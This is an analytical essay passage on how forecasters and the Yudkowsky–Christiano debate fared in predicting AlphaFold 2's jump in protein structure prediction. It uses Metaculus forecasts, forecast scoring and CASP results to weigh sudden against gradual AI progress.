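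| Forecaster | Chance by 2020 | Chance by 2024 | Chance by 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expects a breakthrough soon | 60% | 75% | 80% |
| Gives each round the same chance, if none has succeeded yet | 24% | 55% | 80% |
| Expects a breakthrough late | 2% | 20% | 80% |

One common forecast score is the squared gap between the probability and the outcome, where an event that happens counts as 1 and lower scores are better. If the 2031 question resolves Yes, all three forecasters score 0.04. On a separate question about 2020, they would have scored 0.16, 0.58 and 0.96 if AlphaFold 2 had counted as a breakthrough. Based on AlQuraishi's memory of what he had expected for the finest detail, he belonged in the last row. He could have given the 2031 question 80 percent and still found the 2020 result astonishing.

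An earlier Metaculus question asked whether a program would beat a top human Go player in 2016. The median forecast was around 30 percent before news of AlphaGo spread and rose to about 90 percent afterwards. Because the question covered only one year, it tested forecasts of timing more than a question with a longer deadline would.

Forecasters did badly at predicting who would win CASP even after 2020. In December 2021, Metaculus asked whether an Alphabet company would win the main category in 2022. The combined forecast of 127 people was 90 percent, but no Alphabet company won. An essay on Metaculus, written before that round, put the probability at only 40 percent. Its author thought that an Alphabet entry would probably win, but that the chance of one was about half because the company might prefer to show off applications such as drug discovery. Charts of past scores could not show whether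 Alphabet would enter, just as they could not show in 2016 that DeepMind was about to.

### A dispute over thresholds

AlphaFold also came up in a long written debate about whether progress in AI is smooth or sudden (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021). Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, expects sudden jumps, and AlphaFold 2 was one of his main examples. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, expects mostly continuous improvement.

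Yudkowsky granted that AlphaFold 1 "presaged" AlphaFold 2, and that most of AlphaFold 2's parts probably had precedents elsewhere in AI. But he argued that people can find a precursor for almost anything once they know the result, and that the precursor may have had little practical effect. In his view, only AlphaFold 2 was good enough to start replacing other ways of determining a protein's structure. An ordinary-looking advance in technique could therefore make a method much more useful.

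He added that AlphaFold 2 had shocked everyone in the field, even though AlphaFold 1 had already shocked them. He attributed this to DeepMind's unusual ability to combine many techniques in one complicated system without an existing example to copy. He also mocked the idea that somebody else must have had a system 90 percent as good before DeepMind built its own.

Christiano replied that a field improves quickly when a large laboratory takes over from individuals or small teams, because the newcomer can try things that nobody had the resources for. He said DeepMind could easily move years ahead with AlphaGo because a single programmer had written most of one of the leading Go programs. He expected such jumps to become rarer as a technology becomes valuable and attracts heavy spending. In a later conversation, Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky described this as the difference between an innovation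 and an industry.

Christiano said he didn't know what AlphaFold 2 was good for or how many people worked on the problem, and he guessed that its value was fairly small. He said he would be surprised by a project whose value greatly exceeded its research cost. By that standard, a big jump in CASP scores did not by itself contradict his view.

### How each side fares against the evidence

The scores support Yudkowsky's view of the threshold. AlphaFold 1 averaged 58, which usually means that the overall fold is right but the details are unreliable. AlphaFold 2 had a median error of 1.6 ångströms, close to experimental accuracy. It was the best method on 88 of 97 targets, while AlphaFold 1 was best on about a third of its targets.

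He was also right about precursors. On hard targets, AlphaFold 1 scored 58 and the next best group of 2020 scored about 62, both below 76, which is 90 percent of AlphaFold 2's mean score.

His claim about replacing experiments is less secure. The Metaculus essay, written the same year as the exchange, notes that the number of structures added to the Protein Data Bank each year rose from 2,938 in 2000 to 15,436 in 2020. Its author admired AlphaFold 2 but still expected about 24,000 new structures in 2025, well above the 17,112 that a linear trend suggested, because experimental methods were improving too.

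AlQuraishi, who knew the field well, was certainly shocked, but it is too strong to say that everyone was. The Metaculus forecasters had expected a breakthrough at some point, and there are no dated forecasts from most of the researchers at CASP.

Christiano's explanation fits AlphaFold 1 fairly well, since a large company was entering a field of academic laboratories. The size of the jump from AlphaFold 1 to AlphaFold 2 is also compatible with his view. At the usual pace, it should have taken more than five years, so DeepMind was about three years ahead of the trend, or about five years ahead measured from the 2016 score of 40 points. Christiano estimated that DeepMind's later Go programs were about ten years ahead of the earlier trend, and he still regarded Go as consistent with his view.

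The timing is harder for Christiano to explain. If the jump came from a large laboratory entering a small field, the biggest gain should have come in 2018, when DeepMind arrived. It came two years later, after DeepMind had won the previous contest and other groups had learned from its first system. AlQuraishi's warning that DeepMind could join only once rested on similar reasoning and failed in the same way. Christiano could answer that DeepMind spent far more on the second system, but he would need spending figures to show this, and neither man offered any.

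Christiano also said that a newcomer improving faster than its rivals could produce a sudden gain, depending on when it chose to enter. He bet that newcomers would usually enter while still slightly worse than the existing systems, but DeepMind won CASP with its first entry. However, CASP measures progress only every two years, so any gradual improvement inside DeepMind would look like a jump from outside.

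He has also said that how much he trusts a trend depends on how long and reliable it has been. By that rule, a gradualist should have trusted the CASP curve very little in 2018, since it had been flat for ten years before one small gain and two large ones. AlphaFold 2 therefore counts heavily against anyone who was sure the curve would continue, but much less against someone who expects smooth progress in mature industries.

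The greatest weakness on both sides is that neither made a specific forecast before the result. Yudkowsky says he had been on record since 2008 as expecting superintelligent machines to solve protein folding. That forecast gave a general direction but no date or CASP score, and AlphaFold 2 solved the problem for single chains while being nowhere near superintelligent. Christiano objected that nobody can claim credit for a surprise without saying beforehand what they expected, which applies to his own side too.

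He has suggested settling such disagreements by comparing forecasts over several cases, in which Yudkowsky might give a startling advance a 20 percent chance and Christiano only 5 percent. If they had given those odds for protein structure at the end of 2018, AlphaFold 2 would have counted four to one in Yudkowsky's favour. Each field without a startling advance would have counted for Christiano by only 95 to 80, so it would have taken about eight such fields to cancel out AlphaFold 2. Yudkowsky brought up proteins after the advance had happened, and neither of them had listed fields beforehand, so nobody can say how many fields without one should count for Christiano.
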